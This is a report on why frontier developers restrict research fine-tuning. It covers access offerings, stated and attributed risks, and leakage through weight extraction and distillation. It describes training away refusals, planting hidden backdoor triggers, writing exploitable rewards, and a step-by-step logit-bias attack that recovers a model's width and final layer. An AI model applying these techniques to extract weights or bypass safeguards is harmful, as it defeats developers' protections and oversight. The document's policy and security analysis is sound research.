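# Risks frontier developers cite against unrestricted research fine-tuning

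## What research fine-tuning is and what outsiders can do today

Fine-tuning means further training an already trained AI model on a smaller, chosen set of examples or rewards. Businesses use it to fit a general model to a narrow job, such as sorting insurance claims. Researchers more often use it to study the model itself. They train in a flaw and check whether the usual tests catch it, or train away the model's refusals and measure how much it could help a criminal. The developers of the strongest closed models (chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) rarely let outsiders do such research on them. Unrestricted research fine-tuning would mean letting outsiders do it without the filters on data, methods and resulting models that ordinary customers face.

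Frontier developers cite four risks of unrestricted research fine-tuning. The model's weights or abilities could leak to people the developer never approved. The training could produce an uncensored model, which answers harmful requests, or a misaligned one, which pursues aims its developer did not intend. Papers published from the research could help attackers. The access could also expose trade secrets about how the developer builds its models.

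### Weights and how training changes them

A language model is a formula that takes in text and gives back probabilities for the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers in that formula, many billions of them in a large model, and training sets their values. Anyone who has the weights can run and retrain the model without the developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the weights of a closed model stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders send text in and get text back.

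Good behaviour has no compartment of its own in there. The numbers that make a model decline to explain nerve gas sit among the numbers that make it good at chemistry, so further training can shift both at once. (Developers also put filters and monitoring around the model. Those stay where they are when the weights change.)

In supervised fine-tuning, the researcher supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give. Take a prompt *x* and a wanted answer *y*, cut into word pieces, or tokens, *y*₁ to *y*ₜ. Training lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is:

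$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the weights, and *p* is the probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss falls as the desired answer becomes more probable. The model learns by copying, so someone must first write good answers.

Reinforcement fine-tuning needs only a way of scoring answers. Google Cloud, in *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, describes the loop: the model produces answers to a prompt, a reward function *R* written by the customer turns each into a number, and the service adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In symbols, training raises the expected reward:

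$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}[R(x, y)]$$

Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* includes a sample task in which the model must put arithmetic signs between the digits 1 to 9 to make 100. A few lines of code can check any solution, and nobody has to write out the reasoning behind it. When code can't check the answer, a second language model can grade it using marking instructions. In preference tuning, which falls between the two methods, the customer supplies pairs of answers and marks the better one in each.

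None of this has to touch every weight. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original matrix *W* frozen and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, the correction can be stored as 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many. This correction is called an adapter, a small add-on that works only with the model it belongs to. Providers like adapters because one copy of the big model can serve many customers. Microsoft tunes models this way, according to its *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, and Google uses adapters for its reinforcement fine-tuning service.

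Full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, has higher potential quality than training a small adapter, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. So when a researcher fails to train a behaviour into a model through a small adapter, it is unclear whether the model is resistant to that behaviour or the adapter was too small to encode it.

### One job from start to finish

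A fine-tuning API is a service that tunes a model on a customer's training data and lets the customer use the tuned model but not download it. The customer handles little of the process, as the worked example in OpenAI's customer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* shows.

The customer first writes a file with one example conversation per line. OpenAI's sample file has ten lines, the minimum for a job, each pairing a question about the weather in an American city with the correct call to a weather tool. OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100 examples. The customer uploads the file, gets back an identifier, and sends a second request naming the starting model, the file and the training method. OpenAI then runs the training on its own machines. The sample job made ten passes over its data and took about fifteen minutes.

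OpenAI gives the customer a name for the fine-tuned model but does not release its weights. The name begins with "ft:", and the customer uses it in later requests in place of an ordinary model's name. OpenAI also keeps snapshots from the last three passes, which the customer can call by name in the same way. The customer can set the number of passes, the batch size and the learning rate (roughly, how far each step moves the weights), and can watch the loss.

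Google works the same way, hosting the tuned model in a cloud region the customer chooses and accepting requests through an endpoint. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, lets customers pause a job midway but runs safety evaluations before they can use the partly trained model. In all these services, researchers can query the tuned model as much as their budget allows, but they cannot inspect its internals to see what changed.

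### From restricted to unrestricted

"Fine-tuning access" covers a wide range of freedoms, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. Four matter most.

Ordinary customers can fine-tune models only on filtered data. The provider screens the data they upload, tests the resulting model, or both. Customers can still study whether a harmless dataset weakens a model's refusals as a side effect, or how training on a narrow task changes its answers to unrelated questions. But they can't run experiments that require training on harmful material, which is often what safety researchers are studying.

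A researcher who can fine-tune on unfiltered data can train away a model's refusals and then test what it can do. While the model still refuses every question about pathogens, the researcher can learn little about how much it would help someone who got past the refusals. The researcher can also plant a known defect, such as a hidden trigger that makes the model behave badly, and test whether an auditor who doesn't know about it can detect it.

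Researchers may also want to control the training objective. For example, they can deliberately write a flawed reward function to see whether the model learns to exploit the scoring instead of doing the task. Some commercial services already allow this within limits. Google accepts customers' own reward functions, and Microsoft runs customers' Python graders of up to 256 KB for at most two minutes, without network access. However, commercial services offer a fixed set of training methods, so customers cannot write their own loss function. Researchers would need to write one to penalise a pattern in the model's internal activity, or to keep its behaviour fixed on one set of prompts while changing it on another. Penalising internal activity also requires access to the model's internals.

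The last freedom is the choice of starting model. Customers' jobs start from a finished model that has already been trained to refuse some requests. (OpenAI calls this the "base model", but researchers use that term for a model fresh from its first training on raw text.) If a tuned model then behaves strangely, it's hard to tell whether the new data caused the behavior directly or only by damaging the safety training. Starting from a model without refusal training removes that doubt. It also lets a researcher apply several versions of safety training to the same model and compare how well they hold up.

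The closest thing the large developers offer is a model with some restrictions relaxed for vetted security work. Google sells cyber variants of Gemini 4 to organisations on its Fairwind Program allowlist, and Anthropic lifts its default restrictions on dual-use requests for defenders in its Cyber Verification Program. Both programmes let participants use these models, but neither company has announced that participants may train them.

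Having one of these four freedoms doesn't mean having the others. Google's customers can write their own reward but still face rules about data, while a researcher might get unfiltered data and nothing else. A developer could grant all four while keeping the weights on its own servers. This is the idea behind structured access, which gives researchers what their work needs through a controlled interface.

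### Access in December 2026

Public fine-tuning offers have changed considerably in a year and a half. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, tabulated them in July and November 2025. The last column shows the current position.

| Developer | July 2025 | November 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o; o4-mini by reinforcement | GPT-4.1, 4.1 mini and 4.1 nano; o4-mini by reinforcement | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
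| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; Gemini 2.5 Flash, Flash-Lite and Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.8 Flash; reinforcement in preview |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon (as of June 2026) |

OpenAI opened its self-serve fine-tuning platform in August 2023, with GPT-3.5, and later counted hundreds of thousands of models that customers had trained on it. It is now closing the platform in stages. The software company Tessl reports that OpenAI pointed to its newest models to explain the closure in an email to customers. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI stopped taking jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop taking new jobs from the remaining customers on 6 January 2027.

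The tuned models don't last much longer. OpenAI shuts down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, along with every tuned version of them. A team that trains GPT-4.1 in the first days of January will have its model for about a week. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers won't be able to fine-tune it. Reinforcement tuning ended earlier. A customer pointed out in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, that o4-mini was the only model open to it. OpenAI's shutdown date for o4-mini and its tuned versions was 23 October 2026.

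Some customers can also fine-tune OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which runs them on its own cloud and sets its own retirement dates. Under the schedule Microsoft had published by June 2026, existing customers can keep training GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini until at least April 2027, and can use the tuned models until October 2027. That is about nine months longer than OpenAI allows for using tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and about a year longer for o4-mini. New customers could start only until Microsoft retired the underlying models, which it had scheduled for October 2026. In May, Microsoft also listed GPT-5 for reinforcement tuning, but in a private preview that many subscribers could not use. A university group that had never tuned an OpenAI model before this autumn therefore has no advertised way to begin.

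Google, by contrast, has been expanding access to tuning. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised tuning became generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, eleven weeks after that model's general release. Reinforcement tuning has been in preview since June and covers Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google is a good first option for researchers who want to tune a recent closed model and can accept its rules.

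Even so, Google has been opening its lighter models to fine-tuning. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's frontier model, as open to supervised fine-tuning. Since 13 October 2026 Google has released four Gemini 4 models for general use (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon), but it has not announced fine-tuning for any of them.

Anthropic has consistently offered the least fine-tuning access. Its own public API has no fine-tuning, as Shankaran, the founder of the AI vendor CallSphere, noted in 2026. Customers can fine-tune its models only through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models from several developers. Fine-tuning became generally available there on 1 November 2024 for Claude 3 Haiku, which AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) introduced as Anthropic's most compact model. In June 2026, it was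 still the only Anthropic model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

Anthropic's sample code for tuning on Bedrock specifies the newer Claude Haiku 4.5 as the starting model. That doesn't establish that Amazon offers tuning for it, so researchers should check with Amazon before basing a proposal on it. Google and Microsoft both sell access to newer Claude models, but Microsoft's list of tunable models includes no Claude models, and Google's 2026 release notes for each new Claude model don't mention tuning.

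Outsiders cannot fine-tune the current top models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic through any public offer. They can still fine-tune some less capable closed models on data the provider accepts, and Google also lets them supply their own reward. No public offer includes unfiltered data, a custom loss or a starting model without refusals. A researcher who needs these has to negotiate privately with the developer or work on something else.

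The alternative is an open-weight model. Researchers can train it on their own or rented hardware with any data and any loss, and they can start from the version before safety training if the developer has released it. Cloud companies will run the simpler jobs for them. In March 2026, Amazon added supervised, preference and reinforcement tuning for twelve more open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). By November 2025, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai had published the weights of their frontier models, with no safeguards built to survive retraining.

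## Which reasons developers have stated and which others attribute to them

Only some of the four risks come from developers' own statements. OpenAI has stated concerns about misuse and security, though mostly about kinds of access other than research fine-tuning. Scholars attribute a longer list of fears to developers as a group. Other reasons, such as a shortage of computing power, are guesses based on what the companies do. These three kinds of evidence deserve very different weight in judging a refusal.

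### Why OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the reason OpenAI gave customers in a May 2026 email. OpenAI wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones and that prompting is now cheaper and faster, so it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. The quoted lines include none of the four risks. OpenAI gives no reason in its public notice of the closing dates.

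The email's explanation concerns business customers. An insurer that wants its claims sorted in a fixed format may well need only a better prompt, but a researcher who wants to plant a hidden trigger in a model has to train it, however well it follows instructions. The email therefore explains why OpenAI stopped selling a product, but not why researchers couldn't have fine-tuning by some other route.

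### What OpenAI has stated about misuse and outside testers

OpenAI cited misuse as a concern when it opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning in August 2024. Its announcement, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), describes layers of protection meant to keep tuned models from misuse, including continuous automated safety tests and monitoring of how customers use them. OpenAI gave this reason for checking ordinary customers' models. The concern is clearly relevant to researchers who ask for unfiltered fine-tuning, since they want some of those checks lifted, but OpenAI does not draw that conclusion in the announcement.

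OpenAI gave its fullest account of the access outside testers get in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). By default, they work with models intended for release. When a test requires more access, OpenAI provides it, for example by sharing a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, even a harmful one. OpenAI requires strict security measures for such access and has testers sign non-disclosure agreements.

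Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be harmful to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it in biology or hacking. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than do the fine-tuning themselves. The review took several weeks, and the assessors' comments changed the final procedure.

OpenAI wrote that it chose this arrangement because worst-case training at that scale takes infrastructure and expertise that few organisations outside the major labs have. Long-term secrecy of the weights is very unlikely to have been the obstacle, since OpenAI was about to publish them. The resource explanation is believable for a very large training run, but much weaker for a university group that wants to train a small adapter on a few thousand examples, and OpenAI does not discuss that case. OpenAI hopes to use outside review more widely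 where access or infrastructure makes it impractical for outsiders to run the tests, so applicants who ask to train a model may well be offered the chance to review tests instead.

In the Future of Life Institute's summer 2025 survey, no company reported giving an outside evaluator fine-tuning access before releasing a model. The institute asked companies for the highest level of access they had given. The five options were the ordinary interface, an interface with safety filters switched off, a helpful-only or base model, a fine-tuning interface without safety gatekeeping, and direct access to internal activations or weights. OpenAI, answering about its o3 model, selected the first three. Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) had gone as far as switching off the filters, and xAI had commissioned no outside testing before release.

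The survey covered how far access went but not why it stopped there, so it is evidence only of conduct. More companies took part in later rounds, including Anthropic and OpenAI in the round behind Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025). Participation is voluntary. xAI responded in summer 2025 but not in 2026, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A good grade for outside testing also does not establish that testers could train anything. OpenAI leads on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which cites its broad set of evaluations and varied engagement with outside testing.

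OpenAI's answer indicates that it already lets some testers use a model without refusals. If so, the common explanation, fear of an uncensored model in outside hands, can't by itself account for why OpenAI stopped short of giving fine-tuning access. It must have had another reason, perhaps that fine-tuning can do things that removing refusals can't, or that it costs more to provide.

### What the developers' industry body has stated

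The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, gives one possible reason for restricting research fine-tuning. Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, for instance by filtering its training data. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) warns that someone can get round such limits by adding the missing knowledge during fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model may therefore have knowledge that a helpful-only model lacks. But the warning also covers knowledge added while the model is in use, which a tester can do by pasting documents into a prompt. The extra danger from fine-tuning therefore depends on how much more a model gains from training on such material than from reading it, and the warning includes no measurement of that difference.

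The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends that developers share only the minimum information necessary with outside assessors and protect intellectual property such as training data and weights. It also recommends that assessors show they can handle privileged access before they receive it, particularly when a developer gives them a model with fewer safeguards. The Forum adds that repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power.

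Leakage and trade secrets are therefore stated industry concerns about outside testing in general. The Forum's report does not mention fine-tuning access, and it describes practices that various members use or have considered, without setting a standard. It therefore does not establish why Anthropic or Google turned down a particular project. OpenAI also does not state in any of its documents cited here that it refuses research fine-tuning because of leaks, uncensored or misaligned models, publications or trade secrets.

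### What scholars attribute to developers

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, says that developers restrict access out of security concerns, mainly about leaked intellectual property, reverse engineering and compromised models. The work drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier labs, and three workshops in late 2025, and Google supported it financially. This makes it a decent guide to what people in the industry worry about, but it is the researchers' summary and does not commit any company to these reasons.

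They list seven risks. Fine-tuning comes up most directly under "model manipulation", in which someone with access alters the model so that it behaves in ways the developer didn't intend. The others are theft of the model, reconstruction of its abilities, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that stays open after it should have ended.

Hurel and colleagues illustrate model manipulation with WormGPT, a criminal tool for phishing and malware. Its maker reportedly built it by fine-tuning GPT-J 6B, whose weights anyone could download. The example therefore shows what someone can do by fine-tuning, but not that a developer's research programme made it possible. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that their examples don't necessarily come from outside evaluations.

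A research fine-tuning job normally produces a separate tuned version or adapter, which other customers never use unless the developer serves it to them. Hurel and colleagues warn that manipulation persists and affects all later users, which would be true if someone changed the version that the public uses. When the tuned version is separate, the risk lies in what the research team, or someone who steals its credentials, does with it.

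### Charnock and colleagues on fine-tuning and its risks

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe more exactly where fine-tuning belongs. They discuss evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, not academics in general, and divide the access evaluators might get into three levels, each of which includes the access below it. They match these levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks signatories to give evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term.

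| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Matching standard in the EU code, as Charnock and colleagues read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | Query it before release, query a helpful-only version, switch filters off, read its raw reasoning | Best practice |
| 2: grey-box | Fine-tune it on unfiltered data, change how it picks words, see the probabilities of its output and the responses of safety filters | State of the art |
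| 3: white-box | Fine-tune it with a custom loss function, see and change its internal activity, inspect the safety filters directly | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues clearly place two of the four freedoms that researchers may want, with unfiltered data at level 2 and a custom loss at level 3. They include a model without refusals at level 1, but only for querying. They have no separate entry for training such a model or for supplying a custom reward function.

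The first security risk they list is that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and probe its filters learn what harm it can do and how to get round its protections. That knowledge could help attackers if it leaked, or an evaluator could misuse it deliberately. The developer's reputation could suffer if bad behaviour became public. Evaluators might work out details of the model's design from its output probabilities, or use a helpful-only version to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. At level 3, access to internal activity and gradients (the signals that tell training how to change each weight) could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights.

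Much of this security risk doesn't come from fine-tuning. Reverse engineering from output probabilities is possible only if the developer returns them, which a fine-tuning service doesn't have to do. The cyberattack scenario requires only a helpful-only model, which the scheme allows at level 1. For fine-tuning itself, Charnock and colleagues single out the risk at level 2 that training datasets and methods for bypassing safeguards could aid misuse if someone leaks them or stores them badly. A developer that cites "security" when refusing access should therefore say which part of the access is the problem, because it may be possible to leave that part out.

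The word "security" also covers both harm to the public, such as when an attacker learns how to defeat a filter and may hurt other people, and harm to the company. An embarrassing finding about a model hurts its developer but may be something the public needs to know.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can likely manage these risks. Evaluators could work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Their accounts could expire automatically, allow only the access their task requires, and log everything they do. Contracts could bind them to confidentiality, and for the most sensitive work they could be screened and then work on the developer's premises. Other industries already give outside assessors access under similar controls. Charnock and colleagues therefore judge that developers can clearly provide level 2 access today, including unfiltered fine-tuning,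 and that it is unlikely to pose significant security risks.

The argument is strongest on theft of the weights, since a researcher who never receives them can't simply copy them. It is weaker on deliberate misuse, because a researcher who fine-tunes a model makes something new and possibly harmful, whereas a bank's auditor mostly inspects what is already there. A confidentiality agreement deters misuse but doesn't prevent it, and logs help only if somebody reads them in time.

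Level 2 also has less precedent than "state of the art" suggests. Charnock and colleagues cite earlier access to supervised fine-tuning on custom datasets, with OpenAI as their example. But a fine-tuning service can accept custom data and still filter it, and none of the companies in the summer 2025 survey had given evaluators fine-tuning without gatekeeping. For level 3, Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators have not piloted white-box access on closed models at all. They also acknowledge that the EU code is open to interpretation and that they had only public information about current access. An applicant can cite their levels as a reasoned proposal, but not as a legal right to fine-tune.

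### Cost, engineering and staff time

A developer that doesn't fear misuse might still refuse research fine-tuning because it is a nuisance to support. The computing cost is the easiest part to estimate. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o fine-tuning, it charged $25 per million training tokens, so three passes over 5,000 examples of 400 tokens each would cost $150. OpenAI's own costs may have been different, and training a current frontier model would presumably cost more. Even so, the computing cost is a poor reason to refuse small experiments on a model that already has a fine-tuning service, and the researcher can offer to pay it.

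Limited computing capacity is another possible reason, because chips that are training a researcher's model can't serve customers at the same time. A customer posting in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* guessed that OpenAI lacked the chips to keep the service going, and another, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, wondered whether it wanted to save money. In September 2026 OpenAI paused new subscriptions to its $200 Pro plan after heavy demand for GPT-6 Astra, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI上演“疯狂星期四”，四大发布，一个关停* (2026). This suggests that chips were scarce by then, but it happened four months after the closure notice and doesn't establish OpenAI's reasons in May.

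The engineering effort depends heavily on whether the model already has a public fine-tuning service. If it does, a researcher mainly needs an exemption from the service's filters. Otherwise, somebody has to build the means to take in data, train the model and serve the result securely. That may be a real obstacle for the newest models, but not for every model missing from the public lists, as Microsoft's private preview of GPT-5 tuning shows.

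Of the burdens on developers, Charnock and colleagues take staff time most seriously. Vetting people, setting up restricted accounts and monitoring activity require experienced staff, whom a developer may lack or need elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues suggest that common standards would shorten negotiations and that a single liaison could coordinate each evaluation.

These are largely the same measures that were supposed to solve the security problem. The more carefully a developer guards against leaks and misuse, the more staff time each project takes, so a developer can honestly say that it has no capacity when the need for safeguards is what uses it up. Sawers quotes Rinat Abdullin, the founder of an AI consultancy, who combined the two concerns when he called fine-tuning too expensive, risky and time-consuming for vendors and users alike.

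### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

If fear of misuse were driving the restrictions, one would expect a developer to close its strongest models first and leave weaker ones open for longer. OpenAI is ending new fine-tuning on all its models, including the old ones, which looks more like the end of a product line. Google lets customers tune lighter models but has not announced tuning for Gemini 4. Safety would explain that pattern, but so would cost or simple delay, since tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash also came well after the model's release.

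OpenAI reserves the right to shorten notice periods for retiring models when safety or compliance concerns require it, but it gave active fine-tuning customers eight months. In June 2026 it also announced the end of Agent Builder and of its Evals tools, which customers used for testing. Neither is for training models, so the company seems to have been cutting back its developer products more generally. This fits the reason in the email and makes an urgent safety problem unlikely. A less urgent safety motive remains possible, because OpenAI had committed to testing and monitoring customers' tuned models and may have decided that shrinking demand no longer justified the work.

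Applicants can learn more about why a developer refuses by changing one condition of the request at a time. If the developer still refuses when applicants offer to pay for the computing, the computing bill was not the deciding reason, though staff time may be. If it refuses even when they would work on its premises and take nothing away, leakage becomes a less convincing explanation. If it refuses the same experiment on an old model that is weaker than models anyone can download, dangerous abilities are probably not the reason.

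If a developer lets selected businesses train a strong model on unfiltered data but refuses researchers who accept stricter controls, it would have trouble defending the refusal on safety grounds. The existence of a private preview isn't enough to show that a developer does this. One would have to compare the data rules, vetting and monitoring for each group.

The best evidence that a developer refused a request for safety reasons would be a risk assessment it wrote before the request arrived, naming the model, the harm it feared and the controls that would be enough. Budget papers or staffing plans from the same period could also support a commercial explanation. Outsiders seldom see these documents, but they can ask the developer which harm it fears and what would change its answer. A developer with a real safety concern should at least be able to describe the harm in general terms without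 helping attackers.

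## Leakage of weights and abilities

A developer that cites leakage may mean any of three losses. A thief could copy the weight files. An outsider could calculate some of the weights from the numbers an interface returns. A rival could also train its own model on the answers, which copies the original model's abilities without access to its weights. Each loss calls for a different defence, so a refusal is hard to judge when the developer cites only "leakage".

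Paying customers already query most of these models every day, so leakage is a reason to restrict research fine-tuning only to the extent that fine-tuning makes leakage easier than ordinary access does.

### Reconstructing weights from outputs

The last step in a language model is a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers turn a prompt *p* into a list of *h* numbers, the hidden state *g(p)*. The last layer is a matrix *W* with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and it turns the hidden state into one score per possible next token:

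$$z = W\,g(p)$$

A simple formula then converts the scores *z* into probabilities. The model's hidden width, *h*, is usually a few thousand, while the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) exploited that mismatch. In a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 5, every prompt produces five scores, but each set of five is a mixture of the same two columns of *W*, so all the sets lie on one plane. Two prompts are normally enough to fix the plane, and the scores from any later prompt are a combination of the first two sets. An outsider who sees this can infer that the width is 2. With a real model, it takes a few thousand prompts to find the width.

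In matrix terms, the outsider puts the scores from *n* prompts side by side in a matrix *Q*:

$$Q = W H, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h$$

*H* holds the hidden states, which the outsider never sees. The rank counts the independent directions in *Q*, and in practice it reaches *h*, the model's width, once there are at least *h* prompts. Rounding errors make this count inexact, so Carlini and colleagues computed the strength of each direction and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, the number of strong directions stopped growing at 2,048, the model's true width. Their estimate was within one of the true width for five of the six open-weight models they tried. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

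The same calculation recovers the last layer, *W*, only as *WG*, where *G* is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. Carlini and colleagues proved that, for a standard transformer, nobody can recover *W* exactly from the scores alone.

Commercial interfaces didn't return raw scores, however. They returned log-probabilities, and only for the few most likely tokens. But they also let customers add a bias *B* to the score of any token they chose, for example to make a word more likely. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias to push a token *i* into the top five next to a reference token *R*, and read off both log-probabilities, *y*ᵢ and *y*_R. The conversion from scores to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from both, so it cancels:

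$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query made this way gives the scores of four tokens, so a full set for a 100,000-token vocabulary takes 25,000 queries, and the attacker has to repeat that for thousands of prompts. The attack was still cheap, as the results on OpenAI's models from January 2024 show.

| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
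| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the test and confirmed that all five widths were right, but asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards.

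These prices are out of date because OpenAI and Google both responded by changing their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, stopping customers from combining a bias with log-probabilities in one request, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. The attack still works when log-probabilities are hidden altogether, but their best method without them needed 3.7 queries per score, about fifteen times as many as the method above.

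### How much of a model the last layer gives away

In a model with 7 billion weights, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 50,000, the last layer has 4,096 × 50,000 weights, or about 205 million, which is about 3% of the total. The share shrinks as models grow. The 65-billion-weight version of LLaMA, an older open-weight model from Meta, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its last layer has about 262 million weights, or 0.4% of the total.

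The stolen 3% is also unusable on its own, because it only converts hidden states into scores and the thief has none of the layers that compute hidden states. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning this layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the one before it. The attack depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication, and the non-linear steps between earlier layers break the linear structure it relies on.

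The other 97% may still be vulnerable. Nobody had extracted exact weights from a commercial language model before 2024, and somebody may yet find a method that works on deeper layers. For now, developers can cite this work only as evidence that the width and one layer can be extracted, along with any commercial value the width has to a rival.

### What fine-tuning adds to reconstruction

A fine-tuned model that returns no log-probabilities and accepts no logit bias is no more exposed to this attack than a standard model with the same limits. Fine-tuning does open a few other channels for leakage, which a developer can check one at a time.

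The training loss is the least obvious source of leakage. For a one-token answer, the loss is minus the log-probability of that token. If a service reports the loss for each step, a customer could submit one-token examples one at a time, with a learning rate so low that the model hardly changes, and read the log-probability of any token, including those the ordinary interface hides. To find that a model's width is 4,096, the customer would need more than 4,096 prompts with more than 4,096 tokens tested on each, or about 16.8 million readings. Recovering the whole last layer would take about 205 million. No normal experiment looks like that, and the developer can limit the leak by rounding the loss or reporting only an average over many examples.

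Anyone who downloads an adapter can learn the model's width from it. The adapter's correction is a product *BA*, and *A* has as many columns as the model weight matrix it corrects. A service can prevent this leak by keeping the adapter on its server, which doesn't affect most experiments.

Gradients, which Charnock and colleagues say might help someone rebuild a model, deserve the most caution. Carlini and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which gradients were enough to copy a simple two-layer network almost bit for bit. Later attacks worked on deeper networks of the same simple type. By 2024, none had worked on a commercial language model, which is far larger, takes words instead of freely adjustable numbers as input, and contains components that those attacks can't handle. Supervised fine-tuning also doesn't involve handing over gradients, because the server uses them and then discards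 them.

### Copying abilities by distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make small ones that are nearly as good as big ones. They object when rivals do it without permission.

In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling US AI models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, but acknowledge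 that the technique itself is a legitimate research method.

The routes they describe are all commercial. The companies sent requests through the developers' own interfaces, through cloud providers and through resellers that remove information about the user. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams, and used "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that bypass the ban on Chinese customers. When a developer blocked one path, software switched requests to another.

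Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives counts for its own models.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

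Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying recorded conversations from data vendors, and MiniMax of setting up a proxy service through a shell company to collect them. StepFun appears only in the agencies' list, and Xiaomi and SenseTime appear only in Anthropic's. Anthropic sells the product it says these companies copied, and outsiders can't check how it traced the accounts. Still, the agencies describe much the same methods.

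The NSA, CISA and FBI also say that distillation significantly shortens development times and lowers training costs for the companies that do it. The size of that gain matters for trade policy but not much for a university's request, because a developer may want to prevent even a modest gain.

### Would a few research accounts make a difference?

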